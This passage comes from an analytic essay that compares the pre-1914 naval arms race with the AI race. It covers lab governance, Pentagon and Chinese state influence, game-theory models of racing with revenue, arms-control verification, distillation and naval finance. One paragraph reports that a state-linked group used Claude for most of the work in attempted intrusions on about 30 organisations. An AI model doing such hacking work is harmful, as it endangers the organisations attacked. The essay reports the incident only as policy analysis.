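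The founders use their single share to elect the remaining directors and decide almost everything else put to a shareholder vote. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Anthropic warns buyers of its Class A shares that they will generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote.

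The trust is formally in charge, since it can replace most of the board. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust with the employees' support, and he expects them to run the company more or less indefinitely. The trust's powers also matter only if it uses them. Before the share offering, it could elect four of the seven directors, but one of those four seats was vacant, as the blogger loops noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026). That left three directors elected by the trust and three others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

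The board has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members are the head of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official, and the trust elected both. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

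Anthropic's founders have protected themselves from their shareholders much as Tirpitz's Navy Laws protected him from the Reichstag, but this does not necessarily mean they will go slowly. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research, and that any slowdown would mostly have to be industry-wide.

OpenAI began as a non-profit organisation. In a reorganisation in October 2025, the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept the right to appoint and remove the directors of the business, which is now a public benefit corporation. The foundation then owned only about 26 per cent of the business, slightly less than Microsoft. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had to be satisfied before the reorganisation could go ahead. One of their conditions was that a safety committee of the foundation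 could halt the release of a model. This is a rare case of American officials shaping who decides, and it was possible only because OpenAI began as a charity.

Formal control of OpenAI has failed before. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not run a frontier developer without its researchers.

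Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, and Meta's AI laboratory is part of Meta, both listed companies. Each company has issued special shares that carry ten votes each. These give Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, slightly more than half the votes between them, and give Mark Zuckerberg about three-fifths of the votes at Meta. Outside shareholders therefore cannot force either company to build AI faster or more slowly if its founders object.

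### The Pentagon as a customer

A government might still set the pace if it were the main buyer, as the Admiralty was for heavy naval guns. In summer 2025 the US Department of Defense gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's annualised revenue was then about $4 billion, so the full amount would have been about 5 per cent of a year's sales. For Google's parent, Alphabet, which took in more than $400 billion in 2025, it would have been about 0.05 per cent.

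The $200 million contract is now small relative to Anthropic's revenue. Mowshowitz puts that revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which makes the contract worth a little more than one day's sales. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for all AI and autonomous systems in the financial year to September 2026, mostly for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. That full-year request is less than Anthropic's revenue for the quarter.

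Anthropic has also shown that a frontier developer can survive losing the US government as a customer. In February 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The company's third-quarter revenue was still 45 per cent higher than in the quarter before. The Coventry Ordnance Works could not have lost the Admiralty's orders so easily. Krupp is a better comparison because it made most of its money outside arms, but its arms business was not negligible.

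The government can still hurt a company by putting off its other customers. Anthropic warned investors that the events of February could cost it material revenue and that official hostility could deter commercial customers and partners, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Coventry's lack of Admiralty orders also counted against it in Italy.

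Before the war, arms firms courted the navy by hiring its admirals, but with AI the Pentagon has had to do some of the courting. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed business leaders at AI firms to find out what would make the Pentagon a better customer. The firms found the Pentagon attractive, but disliked its fixed requirements and its slow, unfamiliar contract rules. They wanted quick awards and negotiable terms. Bowne advises the Pentagon to buy more like a commercial customer, which would roughly reverse the relationship that Tirpitz's office had with the shipyards on its Suppliers List.

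The two sides have grown closer since then. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026) describes a wave of "patriotic tech", in which commercial AI companies seek military contracts and present themselves as serving national goals. Private investment in defence technology exceeded $48 billion in 2025, but the civilian business is still much larger. The largest American technology companies spent more than $300 billion that year on data centres and other infrastructure.

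Bego also describes how this could change. If investors lose faith in AI, governments that see it as strategically important may come under pressure to keep the companies in business, and the biggest spenders are already looking for government contracts and support. I think this is the most likely way Washington could become an important customer. It would gain influence over the pace without outspending other buyers, because they would have dropped out.

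### Whether China is different

China's AI developers look like fairly ordinary companies, although many people assume that they work for a state programme, roughly as Tirpitz's shipyards did. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, used its profits to pay for DeepSeek's early models. Alibaba is an online retailer with shares listed in New York and Hong Kong. It publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models and earns money by renting computing power to people who want to run them. In February 2025 it promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. Moonshot sells subscriptions and metered access to its Kimi models, and its investors include Alibaba and Tencent.

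Zhipu, the Tsinghua offshoot now called Z.ai, has closer ties to the state. In 2025 it took money from the investment funds of several Chinese cities. It also has private investors and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its revenue in 2024 was only about 312 million yuan ($43 million), and it lost several times as much.

The Chinese government has more ways to influence these companies than Washington has with its own:

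- **Investment.** Guidance funds are state-backed funds that invest in favoured industries and try to attract private money alongside their own. In January 2025 a national chip fund helped to set up one for AI with 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion.
- **Procurement.** State-owned companies and local governments buy AI services, and many of them rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models in early 2025.
- **Chips.** In September 2025 the internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. Officials want them to use Chinese chips.
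- **Launch.** A company has to register a chatbot with the regulator before offering it to the Chinese public, and the regulator checks what it will say about politics.
- **Travel.** In early 2025 officials reportedly told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they would give away secrets.
- **Exports.** On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get a simpler licence.

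The case for calling this a state programme is that Beijing can influence which chips a company trains on, whether its staff may travel and whether its product may go on sale, and can use these powers together. It has also shown that it will act against a successful company. In November 2020, after Alibaba's founder had criticised regulators in public, they stopped the share offering of Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. Executives who remember this would probably do what the government wants without a written order. On this view, the Chinese companies set their own pace only as long as the government is happy with it.

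One argument against the view that the Chinese state runs AI development as a single programme is that DeepSeek became the country's best-known developer without the state having picked it. Another is that Chinese companies compete fiercely. When DeepSeek cut its prices in May 2024, Alibaba and others followed within weeks, in some cases by more than 90 per cent. A ministry running a single programme would have little reason to let its contractors compete for customers this way, or to have so many of them train similar models.

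Several of the government's policies also slow the companies down. Nvidia's chips are easier to train on than Chinese ones, so if Beijing wanted the best possible model next year, it would let Chinese companies buy as many as Washington allowed. It seems to care more about not needing foreign chips in the long run. Its main AI plan, from August 2025, focuses mostly on adoption, with a target of 70 per cent in important areas by 2027.

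It makes sense for Beijing not to take over the AI laboratories if it doubts that the first country to build a vastly superhuman AI will dominate all the others. The writer Dan Wang also doubts this. In a passage quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, he argues that Chinese laboratories could probably follow closely if an American company got there first. He prefers to talk about winning "the AI future", which includes spreading AI through the economy. Anyone who thought the first such AI would bring that dominance would expect Beijing to take over the laboratories, as governments took over the building of the atomic bomb.

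Publishing model weights would also be strange in a weapons programme, since the German navy would not have shared its battlecruiser plans with Britain. Wang notes that open-weight Chinese models have found customers abroad, including some American technology companies. The proposed export controls could change this, since a company might need a licence before publishing its next model.

I find the case against stronger for now, at least on who sets the aim and who pays. Chinese companies choose what to train and mostly raise the money themselves. The government has much more control over the other two matters, the pace and the finished product, and unlike Washington it has a standing legal procedure for approving a launch. It uses that procedure mainly to control what chatbots say. It could use the same powers to order a halt, and the companies would have to obey, but that is very different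 from a state ordering ships for its navy.

### Models that governments own

A few governments have built their own models. The best known are the Falcon models from the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre owned by the government of Abu Dhabi in the United Arab Emirates. In mid-2023 Falcon 40B reached the top of a widely watched ranking of open-weight models, and a larger version, Falcon 180B, did the same that September.

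Abu Dhabi owned the institute that trained Falcon 180B, but still depended on Amazon and Nvidia, since the institute used up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. In much the same way, the Admiralty owned the Royal Dockyards but depended on the contractors Armstrong and Vickers.

Falcon is now far behind the American and Chinese leaders. The institute's later releases have mostly been small models that can run on modest hardware. Abu Dhabi has meanwhile bought stakes in two of the leaders, OpenAI and xAI, through MGX, a state investment company.

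Two Swiss public universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released a model called Apertus in September 2025, and published its training data and methods along with the weights. They wanted a model that researchers and companies could inspect and trust, and were not trying to match OpenAI.

More governments now want what they call sovereign AI, meaning AI that a foreign country cannot cut off. Bego finds that they are mostly pursuing it through partnerships with domestic technology firms. Before 1914, governments could afford the world's best battleships, even if they relied on private yards to build them. Few governments today could pay for a new frontier model every few months, and those few have so far left building the models to companies.

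## What does civilian value change in a race?

In peacetime, a dreadnought gave Britain a stronger position against other navies and very little else. If Germany had stopped building, Britain could have built fewer ships too, and both would have saved money with little loss to anyone outside the shipyards. A frontier AI model is useful to its customers whether or not its developer has rivals. If all of OpenAI's competitors closed tomorrow, OpenAI would still want to sell GPT-6 Astra, and would probably sell more of it. Two AI developers that both held back would therefore lose income.

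This is the basic reason to expect that agreements to slow down will be harder to reach over AI than over battleships. Its strength depends on the size of the income and on what else building brings. A simple example with invented numbers illustrates this.

### A race between two players

Two players, which could be governments or companies, each decide whether to build or hold. Building costs 4. A player that builds alone gains an advantage worth 6, and the other player loses 6. If both build, the advantages cancel out and each loses 4. If both hold, each gets 0.

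If its rival holds, a player gets 6 − 4 = 2 by building and 0 by holding. If its rival builds, the player gets −4 by building and −6 by holding. Each player therefore does better by building, whatever the other does, and both end up at −4 when they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is a fair sketch of the naval race, at least if both governments mainly wanted security. An agreement to hold would have been worth 4 to each side, provided each could trust the other to keep it.

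Now suppose that a builder also earns revenue *r* from customers, whatever the other player does.

| Result for a player | r = 0 | r = 3 | r = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both build | −4 | −1 | 3 |
| It builds alone | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| It holds alone | −6 | −6 | −6 |

At r = 3, both players would still be better off holding, since each gets 0 if both hold and −1 if both build. At r = 7, each gets 3 if both build, so holding would leave them worse off. Once r reaches 4, revenue covers the cost of building and they no longer gain by holding.

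Revenue makes an agreement harder to keep well before that point. With no revenue, a player that breaks the agreement gains 2. At r = 3 it gains 5, although the agreement is worth only 1 to each side. Suppose the players face the same choice every year, and each keeps the agreement until the other cheats, after which both build every year. A player that cheats gets 2 + r in the first year and r − 4 in every later year. If it values next year's result at a fraction *d* of this year's, cheating leaves it no better off as long as *d* is at least (2 + r)/6. This minimum is one-third with no revenue and five-sixths at r = 3. Fairly short-sighted governments could therefore keep an agreement about battleships, but players with something to sell would need to be much more patient to keep theirs.

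*Dual Use Deception*, a study of arms control by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023), leaves out electricity, semiconductors and internal combustion engines, all real cases of high r, because none is a weapon in itself. They add that including them would have made their theory look better than it deserved. States have never seriously tried to limit these technologies by treaty, but one reason is that both sides can gain from competing over them, which leaves little to cooperate about.

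If building is dangerous enough, the players face the naval dilemma again, however good the business is. At r = 7 each player gets 3 when both build, so both would do better to hold if building also brought each of them an expected harm above 3. Suppose the harm is 4 each, and each player's project causes half of it. Each then gets −1 when both build. But a player that builds alone still gets 9 − 2 = 7, and one that holds alone gets −6 − 2 = −8, so both build.

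Two people who agree about the revenue from AI could still disagree about a pause because they estimate the harm differently. Two contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about whether speed adds to the danger. Miles Brundage thinks competition makes companies cut corners on safety, with worse consequences as models improve. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is when states are unsure how far their rivals have got, and that a faster, more open race would shorten it.

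Competition between sellers can also bring the dilemma back. Suppose a company earns 7 if it is alone in the market but only 3 if both sell, because they undercut each other. Both then end up at −1 and would like to stop, which is a common result in models of races between firms. Their customers, however, benefit from the low prices and would want the race to continue. A commercial race can therefore be bad for the racers and good for nearly everyone else, which seems unlikely in a race to build battleships.

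Conversely, suppose each company earns 3 while people outside both companies suffer a harm of 10. Building then loses 4 overall, but the companies have no reason to make an agreement because they bear none of the harm. Someone accountable to the outsiders would have to impose one. Many of the British taxpayers who paid for the dreadnoughts could vote for the House of Commons, so at least some of those paying had a say in the decision.

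The example exaggerates how final holding is. A company that delays a model by three months still gets most of the revenue later, unless a rival takes its customers in the meantime. If all the companies delay together, they lose much less than they would by stopping entirely.

### AI as a kind of electricity

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, thinks AI fits the high-revenue case. He argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internal combustion engine, and that its civilian uses will probably matter more in the long run than its military ones.

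Scharre tests the idea of an AI arms race against the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more rivals. Military budgets normally grow by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 per cent, and sometimes by 20 to 25. The naval race fits this well. On Churchill's figures, British spending on new warships rose by 31 per cent in 1909–10 and by 33 per cent the year after, and German spending rose by 50 per cent in 1908–09, although Wallace meant military spending as a whole, which grew more slowly. The Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or 0.7 per cent of its budget. In October 2025 Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that the share was still only about 1 per cent. Scharre prefers to call the contest between the American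 and Chinese armed forces an "adoption competition", in which the winner is whoever learns to use the technology best.

The budget share is weaker evidence than it looks. Before 1914 a navy had to pay for every battleship it wanted. The Pentagon can use a model that investors and civilian customers have already paid to develop, so 1 per cent of its budget may buy a great deal of military ability. Scharre is right that most private AI spending is not on weapons, but the resulting models can still be useful to an army.

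Scharre's history also suggests that economic value is hard to separate from military value. In 1790 Europe had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing and China about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62 per cent and China 6 per cent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land. If civilian technology can shift power that much, a government may fear a rival's civilian AI as much as its weapons. In the example, a large r would then also increase the 6 that a player loses by holding alone.

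Scharre worries that competition will lead armed forces to put AI into service before they have tested it properly. One precedent is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Its developers were behind schedule and carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, which later contributed to a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. The developers were not racing a rival, so organisations evidently cut corners even without a race, although a race would presumably make the problem worse.

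Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues more specifically that a general-purpose technology makes a country powerful by spreading through its economy. In an interview that climateerinvest's *China vs. USA* (2026) reposted from the South China Morning Post, he calls the AI contest a "diffusion marathon" and says he expects this spread, or diffusion, to take decades. He thinks the country that diffuses AI best will win, even if another country invented more of the technology.

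Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) bases this on earlier industrial revolutions. Germany led the world in chemicals before 1914, and many historians have treated such new industries as the key to national power. Ding instead thinks the United States pulled ahead because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers and spread machine tools and standardised parts through one industry after another.

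If Ding is right, the AI race is less urgent than it seems. A country that gets the best model seven months late has lost seven months of a process that takes decades, and it can use those months to put existing models to work. For the same reason, a pause in training new models would sacrifice little. Beijing's main AI plan focuses on adoption, which suggests a similar view, and Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, draws the same contrast between a practical China and an America pursuing a machine that surpasses people. But in 2023 Ding argued that China was considerably worse at diffusion than most people assumed, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*.

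Ding's theory may not hold for AI if AI systems take over much of AI research. A short lead could then grow before the rest of the economy has had time to adopt the technology. Machine tools did not design better machine tools, and history has no good example of a lead growing this way, so Ding's cases can't rule it out.

The essay *The AI Arms Race and economic security* from the Bennett School (2026) suggests that people see an arms race anyway because they confuse competition between companies with competition between countries. The leading companies, most of them American or Chinese, are in something close to a zero-sum fight for market share. But if an American hospital buys a Chinese model, OpenAI loses a sale and the United States gets a better hospital. This argument is convincing for hospitals, but less so for products that the buyer might use against the seller's country.

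### The same model as a weapon

A commercial model can do military work with little or no change. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude, its ordinary commercial model, to try to break into about 30 organisations. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The attackers succeeded in only a few cases, but they hadn't needed to build their own model. GPT-6 Astra is also an ordinary product for programmers, despite its hacking ability.

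The uses go well beyond hacking. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) lists target recognition, surveillance, military planning and support for commanders among the uses states were already trying out. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, points out that a model trained for medical diagnosis could help sort the wounded on a battlefield, and one that answers customers' questions could analyse intelligence. Companies such as Palantir sell software that applies general models to battlefield assessment.

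This is a good reply to the claim that AI has nothing to do with weapons, but a weaker reply to the argument about revenue. Suppose military uses raise the advantage of building alone from 6 to 20. A player that holds alone now loses 20, so each has a stronger incentive to build. When both build, the advantages still cancel out and each still gets r − 4, so at r = 7 neither has more reason to want an agreement than before. Military uses give the players a reason to stop only if two armed players are both worse off than two unarmed ones. That may well be true of hacking. A bigger gun on one battleship helped to offset a bigger gun on another, but two countries' abilities to shut down each other's hospitals do not cancel out.

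### What inspectors could check

Even when rivals want an agreement, each must be able to tell whether the other is keeping it. Vaynman and Volpe think two features of a technology largely determine how hard this is.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether the military and civilian versions are developed differently, whether they are kept in different places, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When both use it widely, an inspector who comes to check one weapon may learn a lot about other weapons or about trade secrets.

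Vaynman and Volpe applied this to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons since the industrial revolution:

| | Military use easy to recognise | Military use hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to an agreement | Nuclear technology: needs close inspection, which states can tolerate |
| **Many uses** | Warships and aircraft: states rely on their own intelligence or on limited inspection | Drones, cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons: the "dead zone" |

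Nuclear inspectors can visit a power station without learning much about the country's tanks. Drones and cyber weapons are the hardest to inspect, because a state would have to show inspectors a great deal before they could be sure of anything. Vaynman and Volpe found that states had failed to agree on limits for almost every technology in this group.

Warships were large, took years to build and looked nothing like cargo ships. The naval treaties of 1922, 1930 and 1936 therefore contained no inspections, and each country watched the others' shipyards instead. Such watching has limits, because a technology that is easy to recognise can still be hard to count. In the scare of 1909, British officials knew what a German battleship was for, but they misjudged how many would be ready and when.

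AI has almost the opposite problem. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe expect commercial competition to keep AI breakthroughs fairly public. A foreign government can buy access to a new model on the day it goes on sale and find out how good it is, but it can't see how the other side's army uses it. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone because checking its use could mean opening up the model, the training data and the systems it runs in. They think an army could convert some civilian AI systems in hours. Hickey sees the most promise in monitoring computing power, the one ingredient that takes up a lot of space.

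Vaynman and Volpe conclude that governments should give up on limiting AI itself and try to keep AI-equipped weapons recognisable. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military systems to carry hidden digital marks, or to run on special hardware and separate networks. A partial precedent is the separation of nuclear missiles from space rockets, which used similar launch sites in the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1960s. By the 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, and anyone with a satellite could tell the two apart. But the armed forces buried the missiles to protect them from attack, and recognisability was a by-product. An army that wants to hide its use of AI has no similar reason to mark its systems, and it could use the unmarked civilian model for hacking.

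The theory also may not fully explain past failures. According to War on the Rocks, the treaty against biological weapons has no standing inspection system partly because equipment such as a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. But negotiations over an inspection system also broke down because of political disputes, including ones over export controls and commercial secrets. Agreements on AI could fail because nobody can check compliance or because nobody wants them, and better inspection technology would help only with the first problem.

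When governments can't tell civilian from military use, they may treat all use as military. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, traces this in American export policy. From the 1990s the United States tried to approve sales to Chinese civilians and block those that would directly strengthen the Chinese armed forces. That became harder as Xi Jinping's government drew private firms and the military closer together, and in October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to all of China. Kot argues that how suspicious a technology looks depends partly on who owns it and what their government can make them do. Kot admits that one country's history is limited evidence for a general theory, but the theory fits what happened. American officials said they were aiming at China's army, while one industry expert told the *New York Times*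 that five years earlier such rules would have sounded like an act of war. Restricting chips can also hurt hospitals and banks, which cutting off battleship parts to Germany could not have done.

### Turbines, liners and spin-offs

The naval race did have some civilian value. The engine that made HMS *Dreadnought* fast began as a way to generate electricity. Charles Parsons noticed that a lot of energy was lost between a steam engine and the dynamo it drove, so he designed a turbine that used the steam directly. The turbine ran at 18,000 revolutions a minute, according to IMechE's *Parsons' Turbinia*. Parsons then built a small vessel, *Turbinia*, to show that turbines could drive ships. Maudsley's *Sir Charles Parsons and the birth of the steam turbine* recounts how it raced uninvited through the naval review for Queen Victoria's Diamond Jubilee on 26 June 1897, in front of the lords of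 the Admiralty and more than 160 warships.

The navy adopted the turbine before merchant shipowners did. It had turbine destroyers by the turn of the century, while shipowners hesitated so long that Parsons was ready to buy an old paddle steamer and convert it as a demonstration, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *Parsons turbine receives worldwide recognition*. A Clyde operator finally ordered the *King Edward*, which in 1901 became the first passenger ship with turbines. Brown's *Marine Engineering in the R.N* gives much of the credit to the navy's engineers, who kept working on the turbine's problems and then made the "brave decision" to put it in a battleship. The turbine came from the electricity business, the navy helped make it work at sea, and passenger lines benefited.

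The closest things to dual-use ships were two ocean liners, the *Lusitania* and the *Mauretania*. By 1903, German liners held the Atlantic speed record and an American group had bought one of the main British lines. That year the British government agreed to lend Cunard £2.6 million at 2.75 per cent interest to build two faster ships, and to pay it £150,000 a year once they were running. In return, Cunard had to design the ships so that they could carry guns, and the Admiralty could take them over in a war. Both entered service in 1907 with Parsons turbines. The loan was larger than the cost of HMS *Dreadnought*, but Cunard had to pay it back, and passengers covered most of the cost of running the ships for the next seven years.

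Fast liners turned out to be poor warships. When war came, the Admiralty decided that the *Lusitania* and *Mauretania* burned too much coal to be worth arming. The *Lusitania* went on carrying passengers until a German submarine sank it in 1915, and the *Mauretania* carried troops and the wounded. Germany did arm a fast liner, the *Kaiser Wilhelm der Grosse*, and lost it to a British cruiser within a month. Governments had taken conversion seriously enough to agree rules for it at The Hague in 1907, but armed liners still lacked proper armour. An AI model that finds flaws in a bank's software for the bank needs far less alteration to find them for an attacker than a liner needed to become a warship.

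The arms industry also helped civilian industry in less direct ways. The historian Clive Trebilcock wrote about these in *“Spin-Off” in British Economic History* (1969) and *British Armaments and European Industrialization, 1890-1914* (1973). His examples include machine tools and alloys that could stand great stress, which had many uses besides guns. Some arms firms also had civilian businesses. Vickers owned the car maker Wolseley, and the Birmingham Small Arms Company made bicycles. William McNeill made a larger claim about an earlier period, in a passage that appears in P2P Foundation's *On the Historical Relationship Between Military Technology and Industrial Production*. He thought that wartime demand for iron had left British ironmasters with big furnaces and a strong incentive to find new uses for cheap iron, and that iron railways and ships came much sooner as a result.

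So r was above zero for battleships, but to reverse the argument it would have to cover the whole cost of the ships. Better alloys were surely worth something, but a government that wanted them could have paid for alloy research without building the battleship. The two races also differ in where the civilian value lies. In the naval race, it lay in parts and skills, such as turbines and machine tools, and the finished ship had almost none unless a foreign navy bought it. With AI, civilians want the finished product. Two navies could have stopped building dreadnoughts and kept the turbines, but it is much harder to give up a frontier model and keep what its customers value.

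### How selling a model spreads it

A navy could keep a new battleship to itself without losing anything, but an AI developer has to let people use its model to earn money from them, and some of those people work for rival developers.

Even the American developers that keep their weights secret reveal a good deal by selling customers access to their models through an interface. A competitor learns that a certain ability is possible, and it can test the model as much as it likes. Foreign navies learned something similar from HMS *Dreadnought*, but each then had to pay for its own hulls, armour and guns, and the second dreadnought cost about as much as the first.

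Open-weight models spread much faster, because a second copy costs almost nothing. Developers still have commercial reasons to publish them. Alibaba gains customers for its rented computing power, and a newcomer can win users who would never have paid for an unknown product. Di also sees a national strategy of using free models to attract developers abroad, especially in poorer countries, and compares it to Mao's plan to surround the cities from the countryside. DW's *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026?* (2026) describes cheap Chinese models as popular around the world a year after DeepSeek's app shocked Wall Street.

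For the leading companies, this mainly threatens revenue. Open-weight models lag behind closed ones by about four months, according to Epoch AI, so the leader has about that long to charge for something that nobody can get free.

Distillation lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities even when the developer keeps the weights secret. The rival puts a large number of questions to the stronger model, throws out the bad answers, and trains its own model to produce text similar to the rest. DeepSeek did this with its own R1 model, which it released in January 2025 for others to copy too. It used R1 to help produce about 800,000 examples and trained several smaller models on them. DeepSeek reported that one of these, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 47 per cent for a model of the same size trained by trial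 and error instead.

Copying someone else's model is more contentious. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is legal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing ones. In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). It is standard, and American companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but the complaint is about distilling a competitor's model after the competitor has refused permission. Many in China see such complaints as part of a longer American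 effort to hem in Chinese high technology. In August, the introduction to an interview in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) had described nearly a decade of such efforts.

Outsiders can't tell how much of China's progress comes from distillation, because they can't inspect the training data. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The official has a motive to play down Chinese engineering, and the other two may have a motive to play it up. American developers can make copying harder by closing suspicious accounts or, as OpenAI does, by hiding most of a model's written reasoning, but they can't stop it completely unless they stop selling access to their models.

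In the two-player example, if the player that holds can copy most of what the other has built, the advantage of building alone might fall from 6 to 1. With no revenue, a lone builder would then end up at 1 − 4 = −3, and neither player would want to go first. With revenue of r = 7, it would still get 1 − 4 + 7 = 4, so it would build for the revenue. This commercial motive disappears only if the copies also take enough customers to push revenue below 3.

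The dispute over distillation therefore affects whether American companies could slow down without losing their lead. A company that learns mainly from the answers of a rival's models can catch up quickly but will struggle to overtake it. If Washington is right about the Chinese developers, they would have less to copy during an American pause and would slow down too. If they are mostly doing their own research, they would use the pause to catch up and might then take the lead.

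## Who pays, and what do investors do to the pace?

Taxpayers paid for the dreadnoughts, and once a parliament had approved the money, they had no say until the next election. Companies that build AI data centres use their own profits, loans and money from shareholders. Lenders and shareholders expect a return, and a shareholder who loses faith in AI can sell the same day. Either source of funding can shrink, as tax funding for dreadnoughts did in Germany.

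### British taxes

According to Skold's figures, the Royal Navy's estimates rose from £22.3 million in 1898 to £51.6 million in 1914. The army's estimates were flat after 1904, so almost all the growth in Britain's defence budget went to the navy.

For the first few years the Treasury held the navy back. The government had planned 16 large ships between 1905 and 1908, four a year, but cut this to 12, with only two in 1908. The Liberals, who took office in December 1905, also stopped borrowing for docks and other naval works, so spending on docks left less money for ships that year.

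In 1909 Lloyd George had to close a gap of about £16 million between spending and revenue. Old-age pensions, which had just begun, were a larger cause of the gap than the eight dreadnoughts. The pensions cost around £8 million a year, while that year's naval estimates rose by about £3 million. Lloyd George raised income tax on larger incomes from 5 per cent to nearly 6, added a super-tax on incomes above £5,000, increased death duties and the taxes on tobacco and spirits, and introduced new taxes on land.

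When the House of Lords rejected this budget, the taxes were in doubt for five months, but the ships went ahead. The Commons approved naval spending separately from the taxes that would pay for it, and builders had started the first two of the eight ships in July 1909. In 1911 Parliament removed the Lords' power to block money bills.

Britain even reduced its debt during the race. The national debt peaked at £771 million in 1903, after the South African War, and fell to £661 million by 1914. As a share of national income, it fell from 33.6 per cent in 1898 to 27.7 per cent. Britain could clearly have borrowed to build more ships, and Skold thinks that by not doing so it missed a chance to outbuild Germany decisively.

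The Treasury could therefore slow the navy in a quiet year, but it lost the argument when ministers were frightened. Churchill joked that in 1909 the economists had wanted four ships and the Admiralty six, "and we compromised on eight". Lloyd George fought the navy's spending again in the winter of 1913–14, and the Cabinet nearly broke up before it agreed to the £51.6 million.

### German loans

Germany had more trouble raising the money, although its economy was about as large. The central government relied mainly on customs duties and taxes on goods such as sugar and tobacco, because the member states kept income tax. Dreadnoughts made the money much harder to raise, as the naval budget rose from 259 million marks (about £13 million) in 1906 to 419 million (about £21 million) in 1909.

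The government borrowed to cover the difference. Germany's central debt doubled from £113 million in 1898 to £225 million in 1914. That was 10 per cent of national income, a much lower share than Britain's, though the German states had large debts of their own.

By 1909 borrowing was no longer enough. The chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, wanted about 500 million marks a year in new revenue, roughly a fifth of it from a wider inheritance tax. The Conservatives, who spoke for the landowners, joined the Catholic Centre party to defeat the tax in the Reichstag. The reform that passed relied mostly on taxes on beer, spirits, tobacco and other everyday goods, so the cost fell heavily on workers. Skold gives this as one reason why the Social Democrats opposed the fleet. Bülow lost his job. He had already suggested a naval settlement with Britain, partly to contain the cost, and his successor, Theobald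 von Bethmann Hollweg, spent two years trying to get one.

The army then began to receive most of the increase in German defence spending. The navy's share of the increase fell from 66 per cent in 1911 to 8.8 per cent in 1912 and 1.8 per cent in 1913. Weir also dates the Reichstag's shift back to the army to 1912, the year Tirpitz's building rate was cut.

Germany still had money to spend on arms. Total defence spending rose from 2.8 per cent of national income to 3.7 per cent in 1913, and the Reichstag approved a one-off wealth levy of about a billion marks to pay for the larger army. Four years earlier it had refused a much smaller tax on wealth for the fleet. *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war* blames the Prussian Conservatives and the defenders of the states' rights, who together limited the central government's revenue. Ferguson, a historian, thinks Germany could and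 should have spent more on arms, and that its generals might then have been less eager for war in 1914. His point about the generals is speculative, but Skold's figures support the view that the limit on spending was political, since Germany spent a smaller share of its income on defence than Britain did in nearly every year of the race.

### The bill for AI

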